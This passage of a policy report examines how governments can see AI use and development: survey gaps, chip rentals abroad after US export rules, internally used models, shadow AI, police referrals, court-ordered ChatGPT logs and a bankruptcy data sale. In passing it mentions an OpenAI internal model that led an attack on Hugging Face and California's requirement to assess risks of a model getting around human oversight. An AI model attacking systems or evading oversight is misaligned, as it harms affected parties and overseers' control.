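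The product studied also affects how independent the AI appears. When people use Claude's chat product or Cowork to write a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the median session that produces a blog post or article has a single human prompt. People can therefore seem to supervise this work closely or to hand it over, depending on which product a study covers.

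Even a perfect count of conversations would be a poor guide to how people spend their working day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of their Claude Code sessions. Anthropic estimated that researchers spent 27.6 percent of their time on it.

### From 18 percent to 78 percent

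Official surveys can cover people and firms whatever AI they use, so they don't depend on one company's customers. But their results vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. Businesses answer the Census Bureau's survey, individuals answer the Real-Time Population Survey, and executives answer the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty. The table adds a second Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

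| Survey | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

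Estimates of AI use differ partly because some count firms and others count workers. A hypothetical economy has nine firms of 5 people and one firm of 155. Only the large firm uses AI, and 60 of its employees use it themselves. In this economy, 10 percent of firms use AI, 30 percent of workers use it, and 78 percent are employed by a firm that uses it. All three figures are correct. The American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most.

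Weighting by employment raises the Census result from 18 to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78 percent. This suggests that such differences in what the surveys count and whom they sample are not the main reason for the gap, though Allen thinks they probably are. Allen's other explanations probably account for much of the rest. Executives may know more than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. People answering the Census may think that only substantial use counts.

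In the table, 41 percent of workers say they use AI in their jobs, but only 32 percent work for firms that report using it. If both surveys are right and cover the same people, at least 9 percent of workers use AI at firms that don't report any. Bonney and colleagues also find that workers can use AI at firms that haven't adopted it.

Survey wording also makes a large difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the share answering yes rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Manufacturers' reported use more than doubled. An accountant at a furniture factory who used a chatbot for invoices might reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

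The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of a presidential order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the form now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this was formerly called AI. More businesses have since answered that they don't know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). The government has made its own series harder to interpret just as use is rising quickly. By early October, 24.6 percent of businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3 percent the previous November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

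Payment records don't depend on how a question is worded, but they again raise the problem of which businesses are counted. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a business spending company, and Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the 55.9 percent figure covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction records. Those businesses are probably not typical, since the Census figure for all businesses was less than half as high.

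The surveys agree much more about jobs. When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7 percent reported no change, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent. Anthropic's survey is less useful because about 30 percent of its respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Officials who want to know how AI affects jobs should therefore ask employers and workers, and keep the questions the same from year to year.

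### Customers and computers out of sight

Company studies leave out some of the most important customers. Anthropic's pilot excluded customers on business plans and those that use Claude through the API. Some customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations, and a hospital or law firm has good reason to want one. Anthropic leaves out certain trusted organisations with such contracts even when it runs Clio for safety. The provider can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but nobody can later search the conversations for a pattern that officials hadn't thought of at the time.

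A state can learn something about AI use by having companies identify their customers, without reading what those customers write. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies, which rent out computers, verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long. This information helps to find an unknown developer but reveals almost nothing about how people use the finished model. An identity check also covers only the account holder. Clio found several accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission, and checking those customers' names would have identified the resellers but none of the people using the model through them.

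When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to keep a log and no customer account to check. Payment records also miss this use if the model was free. The Census Bureau's survey can still count it, because it asks whether a business used AI, not whose AI it used. Surveys can measure how many accountants run a model privately, but they rely on honest answers, so they are almost useless for finding a person who does so to plan a crime.

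## Where does AI activity go when reporting is costly?

Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with any provider, but often isn't trying to avoid one. The model may be free, or its user may not want to send private files to a company. The motive is also uncertain for most of the AI activity that officials can't see. People may have moved it because reporting is a burden, because a law bans it where it used to happen, or because the new place is cheaper or better. Only a move made to avoid reporting counts against a reporting rule, so the test in each case is whether the activity would have moved without the rule.

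Agencies that relabel an AI system and developers that train a model just below a compute threshold avoid duties without moving their activity. In the five routes below, the activity happens somewhere else or reaches different people.

| Where the activity goes | Evidence that it happens | Evidence that reporting duties caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad | Strong, though the amounts are uncertain | Almost none, because the main cause is a ban |
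| Downloadable models | Strong for supply, weak for use | A plausible incentive, but no measured effect |
| Inside the developer's own company | Strong | Weak, because the practice is older than the duties |
| Unapproved tools at work | Fair, but self-reported | None for duties to report to the state |
| Products withheld from the European Union (EU) | Strong for a few products | One short delay |

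### Chips in Malaysia, customers in China

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For most of that time, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

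Many Chinese companies took advantage of this. Data-centre staff told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that a common compromise was to train models abroad and run them at home, since running them could be done on less powerful chips. Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, from August 2026, describes most of this renting as legal at the time. It also reports that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, though not all of that serves AI or Chinese customers.

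Nobody publishes a total for the Chinese share. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 percent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. Tenants she could not identify account for nearly another third, so the figure would be 63 percent if all of them were Chinese. She also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad in 2026.

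On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule largely closed this route. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits on chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

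The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. Garcia Herrero thinks this covers almost any AI data centre. The British company Nscale has leased about $3 billion of computing to Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One customer, Tencent, is to use 6,000 newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Even if each were only as powerful as an H100, they would total about eight times the limit.

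The best-known estimate of the rule's effect is a forecast about Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said Moonshot expects this interval would grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

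If the time between releases depended only on computing power, a company that lost 23 percent of its computing power would release a model about every 7.8 months instead of every six. It would have to lose half to double the interval. Moonshot may therefore rely on foreign data centres much more than the average Chinese company does, or its sources may have exaggerated. A delay at its rival Z.AI is even harder to attribute to the rule. Z.AI has missed its November target for a new flagship model, but one source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

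Early market data fit the expected effect but don't prove it. Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rule appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 by 24 November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). A 7 percent fall on one index in under a month could have other causes.

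The clearest case of displacement in AI is Chinese companies renting chips abroad, which they do because of a ban on selling chips to China. They would have done this even if no government had ever asked them for a report, and a lighter reporting rule would not have kept them at home. People often use this case to argue that regulation drives development abroad, but it doesn't show that reporting rules do.

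### Models that anyone can download

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. The November rule doesn't obviously change this, because it depends on who receives the computing power, not who made the model. An American company can still run a Chinese model for American customers.

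Officials could ask cloud companies about customers who run these models on rented chips, but use on private computers is much harder to measure. Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used, since one company may download it repeatedly for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves a million people.

EU law gives developers a reason to publish their models' parameters. The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from preparing a technical file for officials and information for companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". But Meta released its first Llama models in 2023, and DeepSeek was publishing open models well before these duties began in August 2025. Both had commercial reasons, such as attracting outside developers. To show that the exemption matters, someone would have to find developers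 that switched to open release after August 2025 and whose models were too small to count as a systemic risk.

### Work inside the company

A model can do important work before anyone outside the company hears of it. Once a model is trained, the developer's staff can use it to write software, run experiments and generate training data for the next model. Releasing it takes longer, because the company has to test it against misuse, make it cheap enough to run for millions of people and prepare customer support. A company may also prefer to keep its best model private for a while so that competitors can't train their own models on its outputs.

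There is good evidence that developers keep some capable models for internal use. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored well above its best public one, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI had built purely for internal research. The effects can build up, because a model that speeds up research helps its developer make a better one. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the challenges the state still has to address.

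California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report on catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Their public safety frameworks must explain how they assess and manage these risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how they review them before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

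Like incident reports, these summaries aren't public, and officials may not learn much from them. The law doesn't require a developer to say when it began using a new model, how many copies it runs, or how much of its research the model does. It also requires only a summary of "any" assessment, so a company that assessed less would have less to send. The framework partly limits this, because a company that has promised to assess each new model breaks the law if it doesn't.

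EU law covers less. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider puts a model on the European market. The AI Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might count as essential, but this is unsettled. A company that intends to sell a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will cross the compute threshold. Officials may therefore hear of a commercial model during training but not of a more capable one that its developer uses only internally.

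Under both laws, a developer faces more public reporting when it releases a model, which gives it a reason to wait. So far this reason seems weak. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, before any of these laws existed. A delay also costs far more than a report. A company at California's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, and even a small part of that over a few weeks would pay for a lot of paperwork.

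This calculation changes when a model is more valuable for internal research than for sale. Its developer gives up little by not selling it, so even a modest reporting burden could lead the developer to keep it internal. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find any without a record of when internal use begins.

### Staff who don't tell their employer

Employees also use AI tools that their employers haven't approved, often called "shadow AI". *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, published in 2025 by University of Melbourne researchers and the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policies, and 57 percent said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its output as their own.

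Neither figure measures the use of unapproved tools, because an employee can break company policy by pasting a customer's details into an approved chatbot, and can hide the use of a tool that the company provided. The survey found that only 40 percent of employees thought their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with almost half breaking the rules, unless many people were thinking of general confidentiality rules or the answers came from different groups of employees. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, but the university researchers and the large sample make the survey more credible than most marketing.

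Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index* surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries and reported that 78 percent of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft sells an approved alternative to those tools, so it benefits if managers find this worrying. The figure also excludes people who don't use AI at work, and someone who brings a chatbot to an office with no chatbot policy hasn't broken any rule.

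The American surveys that Allen, Bonney and their colleagues examined give a better idea of the scale. At least 9 percent of workers seem to use AI at firms that don't report using it. Comparing the surveys can't show whether those firms had forbidden AI, ignored it, or given the form to someone who didn't know about it.

Employees hide their AI use mainly because of rules inside the firm. Some employers ban a tool outright, as Samsung did with ChatGPT in 2023 after its engineers had pasted in confidential code. Others require an approval that takes weeks, and an employee with a deadline won't wait. That delay is a burden of reporting to a manager, not to the state. A government rule requiring firms to list every AI tool in use could increase hidden use, because managers might then prefer not to ask what their employees use. Detecting this would require running the same surveys before and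 after the rule, with a question that separates forbidden tools from tools nobody has discussed.

### Products that reach Europe late

Companies have openly withheld AI products from the EU, so there is good evidence that this route exists. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with some of their own. Apple released the features on Macs in the EU in October 2024, but not on iPhones there until the spring of 2025. The EU had designated the iPhone's operating system under the law but not the Mac's, so the different dates make it less likely that Apple was using the law as an excuse for software that wasn't ready. They don't show whether the law left Apple no choice or whether Apple was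 putting pressure on regulators.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its upcoming models that handle both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied people living in the EU and companies based there the right to use its image-and-text models. Meta's main dispute at the time was over whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts.

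Google's chatbot Bard is a better example of a reporting duty at work. Google planned to launch it in the EU in June 2023, about three months after its release in the United States and Britain. Ireland's data protection regulator objected that it had not seen an assessment of the privacy risks or any supporting documents. Google postponed the launch until July, gave users more information and controls, and promised the regulator a further report three months later. The demand for documents clearly delayed the product, but only by about a month, and Europeans got a better version.

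All three cases came before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Those duties could still have influenced Meta, since companies knew they were coming. But a company can object to paperwork without leaving Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025 and kept offering its AI products there.

Withholding a product also differs from the other routes because it hides nothing. European officials can read about the product, and people elsewhere can test it. European users lose access to it, and that loss should count as a drawback of the rule that caused it, not as a failure to make AI visible to governments.

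### Rules that follow the activity

Displacement can also tell officials where to look, and if nobody tries to avoid a reporting rule, it may be collecting nothing important. In the November rule, the US government added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that companies would divert chips from there. It could pick those countries partly because activity had already moved. Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports and cancelled leases, which can reveal movement without relying on the companies involved.

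Officials can interpret a move abroad correctly only if they know its cause. A laboratory that opens a data centre abroad after a reporting law passes may be seeking cheap electricity, and an official who blames the law may weaken it unnecessarily.

Some rules keep applying after the activity moves. The November rule covers later transfers of a chip and changes in how a data centre uses it, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's May guidance (2026) likewise based the licence requirement on where a buyer is headquartered, not where it takes delivery. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, so their applications should give the US government its first systematic list of who rents to whom. The list will omit data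 centres that drop their Chinese customers instead of applying.

*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. The rule now puts projects that depend on Chinese demand at risk. It also can't cover work done on chips designed and made in China. These chips are still much weaker, and Garcia Herrero puts two leading ones about 55 to 75 percent below Nvidia's H100 in performance, but the rule gives Chinese companies another reason to improve them.

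Reporting duties can instead depend on where a company's customers are. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so a company can't avoid them by training abroad. Hadfield's proposal to make business buyers check a model's registration works the same way. A company can escape such duties only by giving up those customers, which would hurt it much more than filling in a form.

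A state cannot track a model's internal use through customers, because there are none. It could instead require a short confidential notice when a developer starts using a new model extensively inside the company, a decision that large developers are already expected to review under SB 53. The notice would give the date, the model's test results and the kind of work it does. A developer could then no longer delay telling the state about a model by delaying its release.

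## What else can be done with the information once it is collected?

A confidential notice about a developer's strongest internal model would help officials oversee it, but it would also interest the developer's rivals, foreign spies and politicians hostile to the company. A more accurate notice would interest them more. Data about users carries the same risk, and some of the data AI companies hold has already ended up in places their users didn't expect.

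### From safety monitoring to the police

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for users who break its rules on violence. In June 2025 its software flagged one account, and staff banned the user but didn't tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After a meeting with ministers, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had loosened its criteria for police referrals several months earlier. She said staff could now refer users who hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and would refer this user under the new criteria. At the ministers' request, OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

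OpenAI may have prevented a killing in Florida by reporting a user to the FBI. The 25-year-old man had described to ChatGPT a plan to rape and murder his former girlfriend, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office, and police arrested him. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and got eight years' probation.

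Few people would object to that referral, but the police received only the man's side of the conversation. An officer found that clear enough, but in a less obvious case ChatGPT's replies might show that the user was writing a thriller. Looser criteria will produce more doubtful cases. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to judge them by (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI's regular reports, due from early 2027, would be much more useful if they included the number of referrals that turned out to concern harmless people.

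Governments also request data directly. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security asked OpenAI to identify the user behind certain ChatGPT prompts in a child abuse investigation, possibly the first such case, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with newer figures from its *Trust & transparency*.

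| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The first two kinds of request rose about elevenfold in 18 months, though they are still rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in a life-threatening emergency. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for 62 of the 75 requests for conversations and one of the ten emergency requests. These figures suggest that OpenAI checks the requests, although it may sometimes have had no matching data. The policy does not protect users whom OpenAI refers on its own initiative, since no judge has to approve a referral. Commenting on the Homeland Security case, Stanford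 CIS (2025) noted that investigators can obtain more data from a company that stores more, so the surest protection is to store less.

### When officials already have the file

In June 2026 OpenAI told the US government about its GPT-5.6 models before launching them. It agreed to the government's request to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Stratfor's *U.S.: Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026) describes the partners as government-approved organisations. If the models were dangerous, this was a sensible use of an early warning. But it also let officials decide which organisations got a better tool before their competitors did. The episode doesn't show that they favoured anyone, though published approval criteria would make favouritism easier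 to spot.

Mandatory filings about AI models are too new to have much history of abuse. Tax records, Hadfield's model for a confidential register, have a longer one. American law makes it a crime for officials to disclose tax information without authority. In August 2025 the IRS nevertheless gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people ICE was looking for. That November, after ICE had received the addresses, a federal judge found that the practice was probably illegal and halted it.

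Legislators can also remove confidentiality protections. Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area, as the researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer discovered decades later. Both cases support deleting records on a fixed schedule, because a later government can't misuse deleted records even if it breaks a promise of confidentiality.

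### The ChatGPT logs

A court can overrule a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary free and paying users, but not large business and university accounts or customers with zero-retention contracts. If an ordinary user deleted a chat about an illness, for example, OpenAI had to keep it.

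OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires the company to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep saving new output for accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

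The publishers also wanted to read users' conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, and in January 2026 the court confirmed that it must hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations involving the publishers. The judge upheld the rejection of that offer and dismissed the objection about users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

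Removing personal details has had mixed results as a safeguard. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing its search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also complained that OpenAI had redacted the sample until it was useless, and that it already had about 78 million anonymised conversations in an internal database (Сизов, 2026, in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). If they are right about the database, OpenAI could have produced usable logs with much less risk to privacy than it had suggested.

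No regulator had asked for any of this. But if a law made companies preserve transcripts so that investigators could study incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, litigants could request those transcripts too. Limiting the requirement to tests and internal agents would help, since those transcripts should contain far fewer of customers' secrets.

### Risk scores for sale

Safety data can also be put up for sale when the company that collected it fails. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never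 sell’ data, AGs say*). A buyer would get conversations about sex, self-harm and eating disorders, each with the user's profile and internet address, as well as the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. A safety team can use those scores to decide whom to protect, but an unscrupulous advertiser could use them to find vulnerable people.

In its privacy policy, Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, but that promise proved weak in bankruptcy. The states complained that a buyer wouldn't have to follow the policy or honour requests to delete data. They and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user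 chats* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract also left out all nine conditions the states had set.

On 2 December Character.AI announced a winning bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) stresses that the buyer will continue running the service and needs the chats so that users can keep their accounts. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18, probably in part because the states objected. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and if it approves, adults' chats will still go to the new owner.

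### Stealing from the regulator

Information can also be stolen. Governments have only just begun to keep files on AI models, so the most relevant example comes from finance. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system American companies use to file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and copied earnings announcements before publication. Traders used at least 157 of them to make over $4.1 million, according to the SEC's later charges. The SEC noticed the intrusion that year but didn't learn until August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading.

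A central file on frontier models would attract thieves for a similar reason, since it would bring together secrets they would otherwise have to steal from several companies. The file that McKernon and colleagues propose would reveal which company had the most capable model and what dangerous abilities its tests had found, though it would not let a thief copy a model. Leaking details of how each company guards its models' parameters would be worse, because they could help someone steal the models themselves.

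Confidentiality rules mostly restrain officials. A US criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports from public records requests. The EU's AI Act goes further by telling authorities to request only what they strictly need, protect it against hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. Officials could also read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and leave them there. This would make comparing companies harder, but a single break-in would expose much less.

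### Did readers avoid articles about terrorism?

People may change what they read or ask simply because they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested this in 2016 with data from Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers had revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting huge amounts of data from internet companies. Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects from a Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "al-Qaeda" and "car bomb". He then compared their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits a line with a possible break in it:

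views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the break

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on, c measures any sudden jump or fall in views, and d measures the change in the trend's slope. Average monthly views fell by about 20 percent, and the estimated sudden drop was nearly 30 percent. Views rose until June 2013 and declined afterwards.

The exact size of the effect is doubtful. News drives interest in terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 came just before the break. Penney had to remove the article on Hamas from part of his analysis because fighting in Gaza had pushed up its views in November 2012. His data also covered only desktop visits, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift is unlikely to explain the whole break, because other groups of Wikipedia articles should also have lost desktop readers but didn't show the same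 break. In a study of 282 search terms in eleven countries, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches that they thought could get them into trouble with the US government.

Neither study shows that people gave up anything important, since some readers may only have been curious. The loss would be more serious if someone stopped asking a chatbot about suicidal thoughts for fear of a police visit. Summaries that hide individual users reduce the risk of exposure, but they reduce this fear only if people know about them and believe the company. Researchers could test whether the fear deters such questions by applying Penney's method to chatbot topics before and after widely reported police referrals, with topics such as cooking for comparison.

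### The bill for a small firm

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the AI Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, one that cost about €170,000 to develop. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to €11,750 at the midpoints of the two ranges. A firm might also need a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Consultants for the Commission estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

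The table applies these figures to two invented firms, both starting without a quality management system.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €2 billion |
| High-risk systems | 1 | 20 |
| Duties for each system | €11,750 | €235,000 |
| Quality management system | €261,500 | €261,500 |
| Total | €273,250 | €496,500 |
| Share of one year's revenue | 13.7% | 0.02% |

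As a share of revenue, the small firm pays about 550 times as much as the large one. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system, which in this example costs the same whether a firm sells one product or twenty. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the consultants' figures to warn that a small company could face a bill of up to €400,000. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the study, replied that this was misleading because many firms already have quality management procedures. Large firms are more likely to have them, so the reply suggests a smaller total burden but does little to narrow the gap between small and large firms.

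Reporting is only part of the cost of compliance. The consultants estimated that a firm not already doing any of the required work would spend €29,000 per system, including about €8,000 on documents, records and information for users. The AI Act lets small companies use simplified documentation and pay lower assessment fees, but nobody knows yet how much this will save them, because the high-risk duties won't apply before December 2027.

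### Can a state make a company describe its data?

Some companies object to the disclosure itself. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, the state's training-data law. The law requires a summary covering twelve topics, including who owns the data, how much there is and whether it contains personal information. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

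American courts give governments more freedom to compel commercial speech than other speech. A state can require the disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information under the more lenient of two tests, if the burden isn't excessive. Under the stricter test, it must show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AB 2013 in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He considered the summaries the law requires commercial speech, because customers can use them to choose between models, and applied the stricter test. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would, for instance if evidence showed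 that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The vaguer the summaries are, the harder it is for California to justify requiring them, but more detail would strengthen xAI's complaint about trade secrets.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Supporters of the law include S.T.O.P., a privacy group, whose brief compares the summaries to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free speech, also supports the law. Its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can break this control.

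The same court has been hostile to laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2024 it ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism, and against a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. A training-compute total is much closer to an ingredient label than either of these disclosures is. SB 53 is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it makes developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk. Legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI could void other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

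A court might strike down a reporting requirement even if the reports are confidential. The court applied the First Amendment to the assessments about children even though they were for the state's attorney general, not the public. A state can reduce the risk by asking for dates, quantities and test results, and requiring a company's own judgement only where those would not give officials enough information.

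## Which reporting schemes have worked, and why?

Governments have required reports in other fields for decades, long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects. Four American schemes have a reputation for success: the register of clinical trials, hygiene grades for restaurants, the public inventory of toxic chemicals, and confidential reports from pilots. Each seems less impressive when examined closely, but still of some use.

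### Naming the result in advance

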